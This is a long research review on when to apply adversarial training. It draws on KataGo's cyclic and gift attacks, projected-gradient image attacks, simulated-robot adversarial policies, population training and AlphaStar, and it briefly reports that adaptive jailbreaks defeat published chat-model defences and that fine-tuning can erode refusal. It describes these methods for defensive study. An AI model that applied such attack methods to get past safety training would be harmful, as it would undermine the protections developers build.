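# Adversarial Training From the Start or After Capabilities: Evidence From Games, Vision and Language Models

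## The question and the terms needed to compare answers

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to defeat. Developers search for inputs or opponents that make a model fail, then train the model to handle them correctly. They can do this while the model is learning its ordinary abilities or after it has become capable. It is not obvious which approach gives lasting protection, or what drawbacks each has.

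Attacks on three very different systems show why developers need protection. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, plays better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained opponent that beats it in over 97% of games while losing to amateurs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an image classifier that reads handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, which drops to 6.4% when an attacker shifts the pixels using a single calculation. For chat models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks tuned to each of 12 published defences. These attacks got past most of the defences in more than 90% of attempts, although most of the defences had shown near-zero failure rates in their designers' own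 tests. In all three cases the attacker could study one particular target, and the target's good average performance did not protect it.

### How models come by their abilities

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast range of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using example dialogues, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for answers that a program can check. The model usually learns refusal at this stage, which means declining requests such as those for help with a weapon. A prompt that gets around refusal is called a jailbreak.

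Pretraining used far more data than post-training for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. Post-training used 45 billion tokens by the count in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), less than 1% of the pretraining figure. The gap in calendar time is much narrower, at about 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. The stages also overlap in content, since the midtraining data already include instructions and worked reasoning.

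Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model. It includes much of post-training, as well as later changes such as a customer adapting a finished model to mathematics problems. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data and is not intended to weaken the model's safety.

Game programs mostly learn by self-play, in which the opponent is a copy of the program itself. In KataGo's self-play, the network learns to imitate the moves that its look-ahead search rates highest and to predict who will win. Since each game is a contest, self-play looks like adversarial training from the start. Idealised versions of it provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Wang and colleagues showed that the practical version can fall well short of this. A copy probably has the same blind spots as the original, so it is unlikely to target them.

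### The min-max objective and one training step

For image classifiers the idea has an exact form. Write θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes L(θ, x, y) small on average. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, lets an attacker add a change δ to the image first:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

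S is the set of permitted changes. A common choice lets each pixel change by at most a small amount ε. In the inner problem (the max), the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer problem (the min), the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss stays low at the true inner maximum, no attack within S can succeed. The guarantee does not cover changes outside S, and in a large network nobody can be sure of having found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and the final losses were closely bunched with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-following attacks would not find anything much worse.

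The search method is projected gradient descent. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020) uses typical settings of ten steps, a step size of 2, and a maximum change of 8 per pixel on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Suppose one pixel in a photograph has brightness 120. The attack may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, and might start at a random point such as 123. A forward pass through the network gives the loss on the altered image, and a backward pass gives the gradient. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which shows whether slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. If brightening this pixel raises the loss, the attack increases it by 2, to 125, and moves every other pixel by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss. If brightening still raises the loss, the next step takes the pixel to 127. A third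 would take it to 129, which is outside the limit, so the method moves it back to 128. This correction is called projection.

After ten such steps, a person still sees a cat, but the network may well classify the image as "dog". The weights stay fixed during these steps. The training program then runs the altered image through the network once more with the label "cat" and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It starts a new search for the next batch of images, using the updated network.

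An ordinary training update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with ten attack steps adds ten of each, making eleven times the work. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the general ratio as K + 1 for K steps. The method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduces the work by taking the gradient for the image from the same backward pass that updates the weights. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that a single attack step can be enough if it starts from a random point. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their one-step training reached 46% robust accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under a stated attack), compared with 51% for seven-step training in the same fast set-up. When the single step started from the unaltered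 image, robust accuracy ended at zero because the network had learned to handle only the weak attack.

Attacks on text take far more computation than attacks on images. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient-based method takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to build a single 20-token suffix. Many developers therefore train language models on stored attacks, which do not change as the model changes. Nasr and colleagues found that such training fails quickly against new attacks. They argue, based on experience with images, that only searching for attacks during training gives meaningful robustness, and then only against the kind of attack searched for.

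### Separating timing from dose and from the attacker

Adversarial pressure is any training signal from inputs or opponents chosen to make the model fail. It is early if it acts from the first steps of training, concurrent if it acts alongside later capability training, and late if it comes after capability training has finished. The method of Mądry and colleagues is early because it replaces every image with an attacked one from the start. People often describe refusal training as late, but post-training now also teaches reasoning and coding, and attacks during that training count as concurrent.

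Comparisons across these positions are easy to get wrong. Suppose a company trains model A on attack examples throughout training, and model B on them only at the end.

| Model | Timing of attack examples | Number of examples | Attacker in the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | throughout | 1,000,000 | replays old attacks | 10% |
| B | at the end | 50,000 | builds new attacks against B | 60% |
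| A, retested | throughout | 1,000,000 | builds new attacks against A | 38% |
| C | at the end | 1,000,000 | builds new attacks against C | 40% |

In the first two rows, early-trained A fails 50 percentage points less often than late-trained B, but only 2 of those points come from timing. A also had twenty times the dose, meaning the amount of adversarial training whenever it comes, and it faced an attacker that did not adapt. Against an attacker that does adapt, A's failure rate rises by 28 points. A late-trained model given the full dose fails 20 points less often than B. The attacker can matter even more in practice. When Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained an old attacker against a hardened KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

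In a fair test, all models have the same size and total compute, and train on the same ordinary data and the same number and kind of adversarial examples. Evaluators then build a new attack against each model, with equal access and an equal budget. The training setup in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this standard. Its control models train on an equal number of tokens of unrelated text, and all models then go through identical instruction training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) vary the starting point directly, but acknowledge that models that started earlier also received more safety data.

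Even when the dose is equal, the model has seen late examples more recently than early ones when it is tested. Developers also usually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, towards the end of training, so a late example moves the weights less than an early one. Gupta and colleagues found that a late switch to attacked images did harm specifically when it came after such a reduction. That harm may have more to do with the lower learning rate than with how mature the model was.

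### Why timing might matter

The case for starting adversarial training early is that a late fix may change only how a model uses its internal features, not the features themselves. A model learns these features during training, such as a detector for fur or a representation of whether a request is dangerous, and its later layers combine them into an answer. If a late fix leaves the features unchanged, an attacker could bypass the fix, and a little further training could reverse it.

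Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, partly supports this picture. He compared six language models before and after post-training, asking them whether a human or an AI had written a text. Simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal activity distinguished the two well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers somewhat worse on average. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training instead corrected answers that several of them had been getting wrong, even though the truth could be read from their internal activity all along. In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the models' answers used information already present in the models. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, however, the change in authorship judgements traced back to weights in the early layers, so it was not superficial. Laubrock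 did not test attacks, so it is still a conjecture that a change in readout is easy to undo.

The opposite intuition is that a model early in training has nothing worth defending, because an attack on a network that cannot yet tell cats from dogs exposes no particular weakness. Gupta and colleagues checked this by saving attacks from successive points in training and running them on the finished classifier, which treated those from the initial phase much like ordinary images. Early attacks may also do harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that the strongest attacks push images far into another class's region, and that fitting these at the outset makes learning extremely difficult. Their remedy is to start with mild attacks and strengthen them as the network improves, rather than to wait. Mądry and colleagues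 found that small networks trained against strong attacks ended up giving the same answer for every image, but the cause was too little capacity, so the result bears on timing only by analogy.

A small amount of later training data can outweigh a great deal of earlier data, so what a model learns early is not necessarily deeply ingrained either. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The documents came after pretraining, so the experiment does not test what a model learns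 in the very first steps of training.

### Three yardsticks

Durability is how well robustness survives adaptive attacks (attacks newly built or trained against the defended model) and further training. A model may withstand one and not the other. For example, a chat model could resist every new adversarial prompt but stop refusing harmful requests after a few hours of benign fine-tuning.

Capability cost covers both extra compute and lost performance on ordinary inputs. For image classifiers, that performance is measured by clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images classified correctly. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network still classified only 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack.

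A fix is shallow if it is easy to defeat. It works on the cases in its training data but fails on close variants, such as a reworded version of a known jailbreak, or it disappears after slight further training. Shallowness is narrower than a lack of durability. A fix that fails only after an attacker spends months finding an entirely new kind of attack is not fully durable, but it may be far from shallow.

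### Safety data that is not adversarial

Much of the evidence on early training in language models comes from ordinary training on well-chosen data, rather than adversarial training in the min-max sense. Sam and colleagues, for example, use harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) adds synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Neither method includes the inner maximisation, because the developers prepare the text in advance and do not search for inputs that make the current model fail.

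Such data still bears on the question, because the argument for starting early is mostly about when features form, and that applies to refusal examples as much as to attacks. It can show whether what a model learns in pretraining persists through later training. It is weaker evidence that the model will resist an adaptive attacker, because the training never simulated one. Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through identical post-training, and that adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training captured most of the benefit. Early training on this kind of data may therefore not have to begin at the first step.

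## KataGo: adversarial games added to a superhuman Go program

KataGo was already stronger than any human when its developer, David Wu, first added adversarial positions to its training in December 2022. Researchers have since trained new adversaries against several of the later networks. The case therefore shows how well adversarial training that starts late holds up against adaptive attackers, in a game where players can only place a stone or pass.

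In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Much of the skill is in judging many moves ahead which groups will survive.

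### How KataGo chooses moves and learns

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible next move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo uses both to choose its move through a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves that the policy head rates highly or that led to good positions in earlier passes. When the pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the estimates for the moves that led there. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before each move. More visits make it stronger but slower. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to play above the best human level.

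In self-play, the program chooses moves for both sides in this way. The search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, so the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate throughout training. But the network learns most about the positions that two copies of KataGo tend to reach against each other.

### The cyclic attack

A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a closed ring, usually around some of the opponent's stones. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that lures KataGo into building such a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside first, which Tseng and colleagues say an amateur would manage virtually every time. But KataGo's value head typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move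 before the capture.

The adversary's network has about 1 million weights, compared with 47 million in the KataGo network it beats, and starts from random values. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and trains only on its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searches ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. It can query the network on any position but can't see the weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues began with an early version of KataGo playing without search, and moved on to later versions and more search as the adversary improved.

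The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained used a different method. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hard-coded rule against premature passing stopped this adversary in all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the protected program, the new adversary learned the cyclic attack. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 GPU. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of KataGo's own training compute, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated it at 10%.

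People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

Wu's explanation, which *Go has been un-solved* discusses, is that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a branching tree and fails when the stones close into a ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he says ordinary training does not correct this because cyclic groups are rare in self-play and come in a vast number of kinds, which differ in ring size, the strength of the stones inside and the liberties on each side. KataGo has to learn to handle every kind, because an adversary needs to find only one that it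 misjudges.

### Seeding self-play with adversarial positions

As a defence, Wu started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions with a cyclic attack already under way. As Go players found other versions of the attack online, he added positions from those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still played both sides of these games, so it trained on cyclic fights but never played against the adversary.

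Training on adversarial games worked well against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against patched networks. After that, it won 47% of games with KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still using a cyclic attack but in a slightly different form.

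Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks. The December 2023 network had received more than three times as much of this adversarial training as the May network, but a further retrained cyclic adversary still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversarial training had narrowed the range of attacks that worked.

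The researchers started another adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet discovered cyclic attacks, and it found a new "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo then needs to recapture one. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and a seemingly dead group of the adversary's survives. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu notes that the superko rule almost never affects the right move, and that the same shape is usually harmless in real games. When he changed the superko setting in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a cyclic mistake, and the attack's success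 falls sharply beyond about 1,000 visits.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that Wang and colleagues had developed against the May 2023 network for another 293 GPU-days. The adversary learned to induce a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

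This defence is strictly a case of concurrent pressure, because KataGo kept training on ordinary games throughout. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the training run had used about 23,100 GPU-days when the seeding began and 41,500 by May 2024, so over two-fifths of the compute to that date came afterwards. However, only a tiny share of the games were seeded this way. KataGo also starts 14% of its self-play games from other positions that rarely arise naturally. Some come from the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously hard opening sequence that early versions misplayed, and adding them eventually corrected the weakness. Hand-picked positions can therefore repair a known fault in a strong program. But this opening is a narrower target than the whole family of cyclic groups, and Tseng and colleagues did not train an adversary to look for variations on it.

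### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried much more adversarial training. They started from the June 2022 network, which had no adversarial training, and alternated between training it to beat the current adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved network. In each of the nine rounds, the network played 18% of its games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself. Developers have since applied a similar attacker-defender design to language models.

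They chose that mix to protect ordinary playing strength. In preliminary tests, cutting self-play to 80% of the training data or less often weakened the network considerably, while raising it to 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary. They also cut the learning rate to a tenth of KataGo's default, because the default caused a large initial drop in strength.

Within each round, the defender soon won more than 95% of games against the current adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, helped by a training window that held the games from every previous round. Forgetting earlier attacks therefore does not explain why the final defender lost to new ones.

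The ninth adversary, which the defender never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and the adversaries it descended from took 26% as much compute as training the defender. Its predecessors had trained against each earlier version of the defender, an advantage an outsider would lack, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries with access only to the final version. The first used less than 5% of the defender's compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The second, which began each game by passing several times, showed a similar pattern.

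The table gives the win rates Tseng and colleagues list for each pairing. A dash means they list no figure for that level of search.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| May 2023, seeded positions | retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
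| December 2023, seeded positions | gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, seeded positions | large-ring cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | first outsider | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | second outsider | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The nine rounds made the defender clearly harder to attack at 4,096 visits, but they seem to have helped little at 256. At 256 visits, the first outsider was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, both outsiders stalled, whereas the original adversary's skill had quickly carried over to high levels of search. But a stalled attack is weak evidence of safety, because the original adversary had also made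 little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. The ninth adversary's results show that the defender still had weaknesses under heavy search.

Adversarial training weakened ordinary play only modestly. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was 107 points weaker than the original network on the Elo scale of playing strength and lost 66% of games against it, but it remained far stronger than any human. Most of the compute went to finding attacks. Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defender took 282, or about 1.3% of the compute used to train the original network.

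All nine adversaries exploited cyclic groups. They varied the size and position of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it, but a person who knew how to stop one adversary would almost certainly know how to stop them all. The defender learned to handle each variant it met without learning the general principle for stopping them.

Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of an earlier patched network to see what adversarial training changes. They compared nearly identical board positions, only one of which contained a closed ring. Activity differed clearly in a few channels of the 26th layer, with no comparable pattern in earlier layers. Adversarial training had changed activity in the same channels in a similar way. This fits the idea that adversarial training added late adjusts a small part of the network, although they present the finding as a lead for further work.

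### Changing the network

One possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so counting liberties from local patterns might fail on it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned from scratch by self-play, with no adversarial positions, and training took 563 GPU-days. With enough search it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third largely through a mistake in the Flying Dagger, because its training did not include the positions that had corrected this fault in KataGo.

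A cyclic adversary, retrained from the original, won 78% of games against the transformer program at 65,536 visits. This attack took a lot of compute compared with the others. The retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, and with the original adversary's training included, the total was more than four times the compute used to train the transformer program. But the original adversary still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, though it had never trained against a transformer and played ordinary Go worse than most amateurs.

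Combining convolutional and transformer layers may make a network more resistant to the cyclic attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), compared a convolutional network with one that also contained transformer layers. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. Starting from 24 positions that already contained cyclic patterns, the original adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one, a large difference for a change that involved no adversarial training. However, the adversary was not retrained against either network, and other results in Go suggest that a newly trained one would succeed more often.

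KataGo now has newer networks than the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked, so the win rates of those attacks do not carry over directly. The KataGo project's training page lists a larger network design from May 2024 and a still larger one from April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes a later release of transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often.

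There are signs that the weakness has survived. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports a livestream in which Ke Jie, winner of eight world titles, said that people can now beat the strongest programs by imitating the chaotic play of weak adversarial AIs, even after giving the program nine stones. The article doesn't name a current network or include game records, so it is only anecdotal evidence about the newest versions.

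### Narrow repairs or uniform self-play

These results could mean that patches to an already capable program protect it against only a narrow range of attacks. Each patch nearly eliminated the attacks it covered, but small variations on them still worked. Greater variety in training helped somewhat, since the defender trained through nine rounds held up better at high search against attackers from outside its training than the seeded networks did against their retrained attackers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attackers had different starting points and amounts of training.

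Alternatively, the early pressure from self-play may be too uniform. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already removed the easily found weaknesses, but it gives the program little practice in positions that neither copy of the program tends to create. Tseng and colleagues favour this explanation because other Go programs trained in a similar way share the weakness, and the transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause.

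In their transformer experiment, they enlarged the network twice during training, each time starting the larger version from random weights and first training it on games that the smaller one had played. Vulnerability to cyclic attacks dropped at each switch, then quickly returned as the larger network learned from those games. The weakness can therefore pass from one network to another through self-play data, even when no weights are copied.

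But self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network only on human games and it was still easy to attack. A lack of varied cyclic positions in the training data would explain both results. It would also explain why patches stay narrow, since each one adds only a few examples from a very large family of positions. If so, the two readings are compatible, and variety in the training data may matter as much as the timing of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents as one way to add variety.

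The evidence on when the weakness forms does not show how early a defence should start. In the transformer program, vulnerability to cyclic attacks appeared early in training and did not appear to fade as the program grew stronger, which suggests that there was a flaw to correct long before the program became expert. In KataGo, however, Wang and colleagues found that attacks effective against a very early version did not work well on later ones. Their final adversary beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not the very early one. Using adversaries only at the very beginning might therefore have trained KataGo against flaws that would have disappeared anyway.

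No run trained a Go program from random initialisation against trained adversaries, so this case does not directly test early pressure. KataGo was already superhuman when work on its defences began, and the transformer program's training included no adversaries. A direct test would train two Go programs from random initialisation, one with adversaries throughout and the other with adversaries only at the end. Training the defenders would take relatively little compute, at 563 GPU-days each. Finding enough different attacks would be harder, since the nine-round experiment used 18 times as much compute on attackers as on the defender and still produced only variations on the cyclic attack.

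## Training against a population of opponents from the start

Wang and colleagues suggested training Go programs against many different opponents. Researchers had already proposed this for simulated robots, after a late fix failed there too. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner tries to reach a finish line and the blocker tries to stop it.

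The robots in this set of games had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many. The new blocker never learned to stand up, but it won about 87% of games, compared with about 48% for the normal blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the falls.

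Gleave and colleagues then fine-tuned the runner against the adversary, whose win rate dropped to around 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Another runner, which alternated randomly between the two opponents, did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. When they repeated the attack on the fine-tuned runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had.

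The new adversaries won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The fix therefore seems to have protected the runner from more than the exact behaviour it trained on, unlike KataGo's patches, which mostly failed against variations on the same attack. But the runner was still vulnerable to tripping, and probably had been before the fix, since the new adversaries also beat the original runner. Gleave and colleagues proposed training against a growing pool of varied opponents instead.

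### Cycles and local equilibria

In rock-paper-scissors, a program can train by self-play without making progress. Suppose it always plays rock. Training against a copy of itself teaches it to play paper, the next round teaches it scissors, and the one after that brings it back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program never becomes harder to beat. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) points out that an opponent can fully exploit any player whose moves are predictable.

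Exploitability measures this weakness. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the average score the best possible opponent can get against a fixed strategy. Here, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the games and loses 20%, for an average score of 0.3. Always playing rock would score −0.1 and always playing scissors −0.2, so the player's exploitability is 0.3. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

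One way to stop the cycle is to keep the old opponents. In fictitious play, each new strategy is the best response to the average of all earlier ones, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, that average approaches an equilibrium. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this into policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The method keeps a population of agents and repeats four steps:

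1. Play the agents against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose how often each agent should serve as an opponent, for example by computing the equilibrium of the game in which each player picks an agent from the population.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn in those proportions.
4. Add the new agent to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium now uses only paper, and the next agent learns scissors. These steps match the self-play cycle, but the population now contains all three moves. Its equilibrium uses each a third of the time, and no new agent can beat that mixture. The example is a worst case for the method because the population had to include every possible strategy. That would be impossible in a large game, and each addition requires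 a full run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error from rewards).

Self-play can also get stuck without cycling. For example, a program might learn to fight well with ground units in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies. Its first clumsy attempts to use aircraft will lose games, so training discourages them, even if skilled use of aircraft would win. Two copies of the program can settle into a local equilibrium, in which neither gains from a small change in strategy but a very different strategy would beat both. Gleave and colleagues expect their attack to work in this situation because an adversary that starts from random weights is likely to develop a different style of play.

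Opponents that start from different random weights might find several such strategies while the main agent is still learning. This is less certain than in the rock-paper-scissors example, because the opponents could all settle on similar play.

### Laser Tag and Simple Push

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the idea in two small games by training one agent, the protagonist, against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a fixed protagonist and improving the protagonist against fixed opponents. Every agent trained for the same number of timesteps, 25 million in the main tests. The researchers then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million timesteps. For each setting, they trained five protagonists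 and attacked each one three times.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles, gaining a point for hitting the other with a beam of light and losing one for being hit. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to outperform victims trained by self-play, although some of those victims were hard to beat. Czempin and Gleave also trained victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally made the attack take longer, with diminishing returns. Adversaries needed almost twice as many timesteps against victims trained with 80 opponents as against those trained by self-play.

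The benefit did not last against adversaries that kept training, which eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average. Against the self-play victims, the adversaries' average results worsened after about 20 million timesteps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of training. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against self-play victims is less stable. This later decline offers a self-play victim little protection, because an attacker could save the best version of the adversary and use that.

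Simple Push has two landmarks, one of which is the real target. One player knows which it is and tries to get close to it. The other must work out the target from the informed player's behaviour, then get close to it and keep the informed player away. The researchers could not find a successful attack until they added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 meaningless signals. An ideal player would ignore the signals, but they gave an adversary another way to confuse its victim. After 25 million timesteps, an adversary in the informed role scored almost twice as much against a self-play victim as the victim's original partner had.

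Training the guessing player against a population largely removed this advantage. Under attack, it did about as well as the self-play victim had done against its ordinary partner. Populations of 4, 8 or 16 opponents gave no clear benefit over a population of two. Adversaries outperformed this player only if they trained for at least as long as it had, and even after twice as long their advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave suggest that two opponents are enough because Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation.

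These experiments test the variety of opponents more directly than the timing. The self-play and population-trained victims had equal amounts of training, but no victim trained by self-play first and against the population afterwards, so introducing the population later might have worked just as well.

### When the extra compute is worth paying for

Training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as many timesteps as training the protagonist alone. For 80 opponents in Laser Tag, this comes to 81 × 25 million, or 2.025 billion timesteps, 2 billion of them for the opponents. The training an attacker needed rose from under 15 million timesteps to almost twice that, an increase of less than 15 million. The developer therefore ran more than 130 extra timesteps for each one added to the attacker's training.

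The developer does this extra training only once, while every attacker who starts from scratch has to train for longer. If more than about 130 attackers did so, their combined extra training could exceed the developer's. But attackers can share a successful adversary, and then only one of them has to train it. The tradeoff is much better for the developer in Simple Push, where two opponents bring the total to 75 million timesteps, three times the protagonist's own training.

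Czempin and Gleave think the overhead is often tolerable. A developer who offers a model only through an online service can limit how many games an attacker plays against it, so doubling the number required might make the attack infeasible. This would not protect an open-source program such as KataGo, which attackers can run on their own computers. The developer may also have far more compute than the likely attackers, though Czempin and Gleave don't expect the defence to stop a nation-state. And once self-play has stopped improving an agent, the developer can use spare compute to train it against a population. How the overhead grows in more complex games is unknown, but Czempin and Gleave expect it to depend more on the number of broad strategies than on the size of the game.

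### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained against a population of opponents in a far more complex game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, after which it ranked above 84% of human players. It then trained for 44 days in a "league" of agents, so it faced varied opponents during later capability training rather than from the very start.

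The league had twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three playable races:

- **Main agents** (one per race) are the programs that the developers want to make strong and robust.
- **Main exploiters** (one per race) look for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once they beat all three in more than 70% of games, or run out of time, the league stores a frozen copy and resets them to the human-imitating network.
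- **League exploiters** (two per race) look for strategies that beat the whole league. The league stores copies of them under similar rules, but resets them only a quarter of the time.

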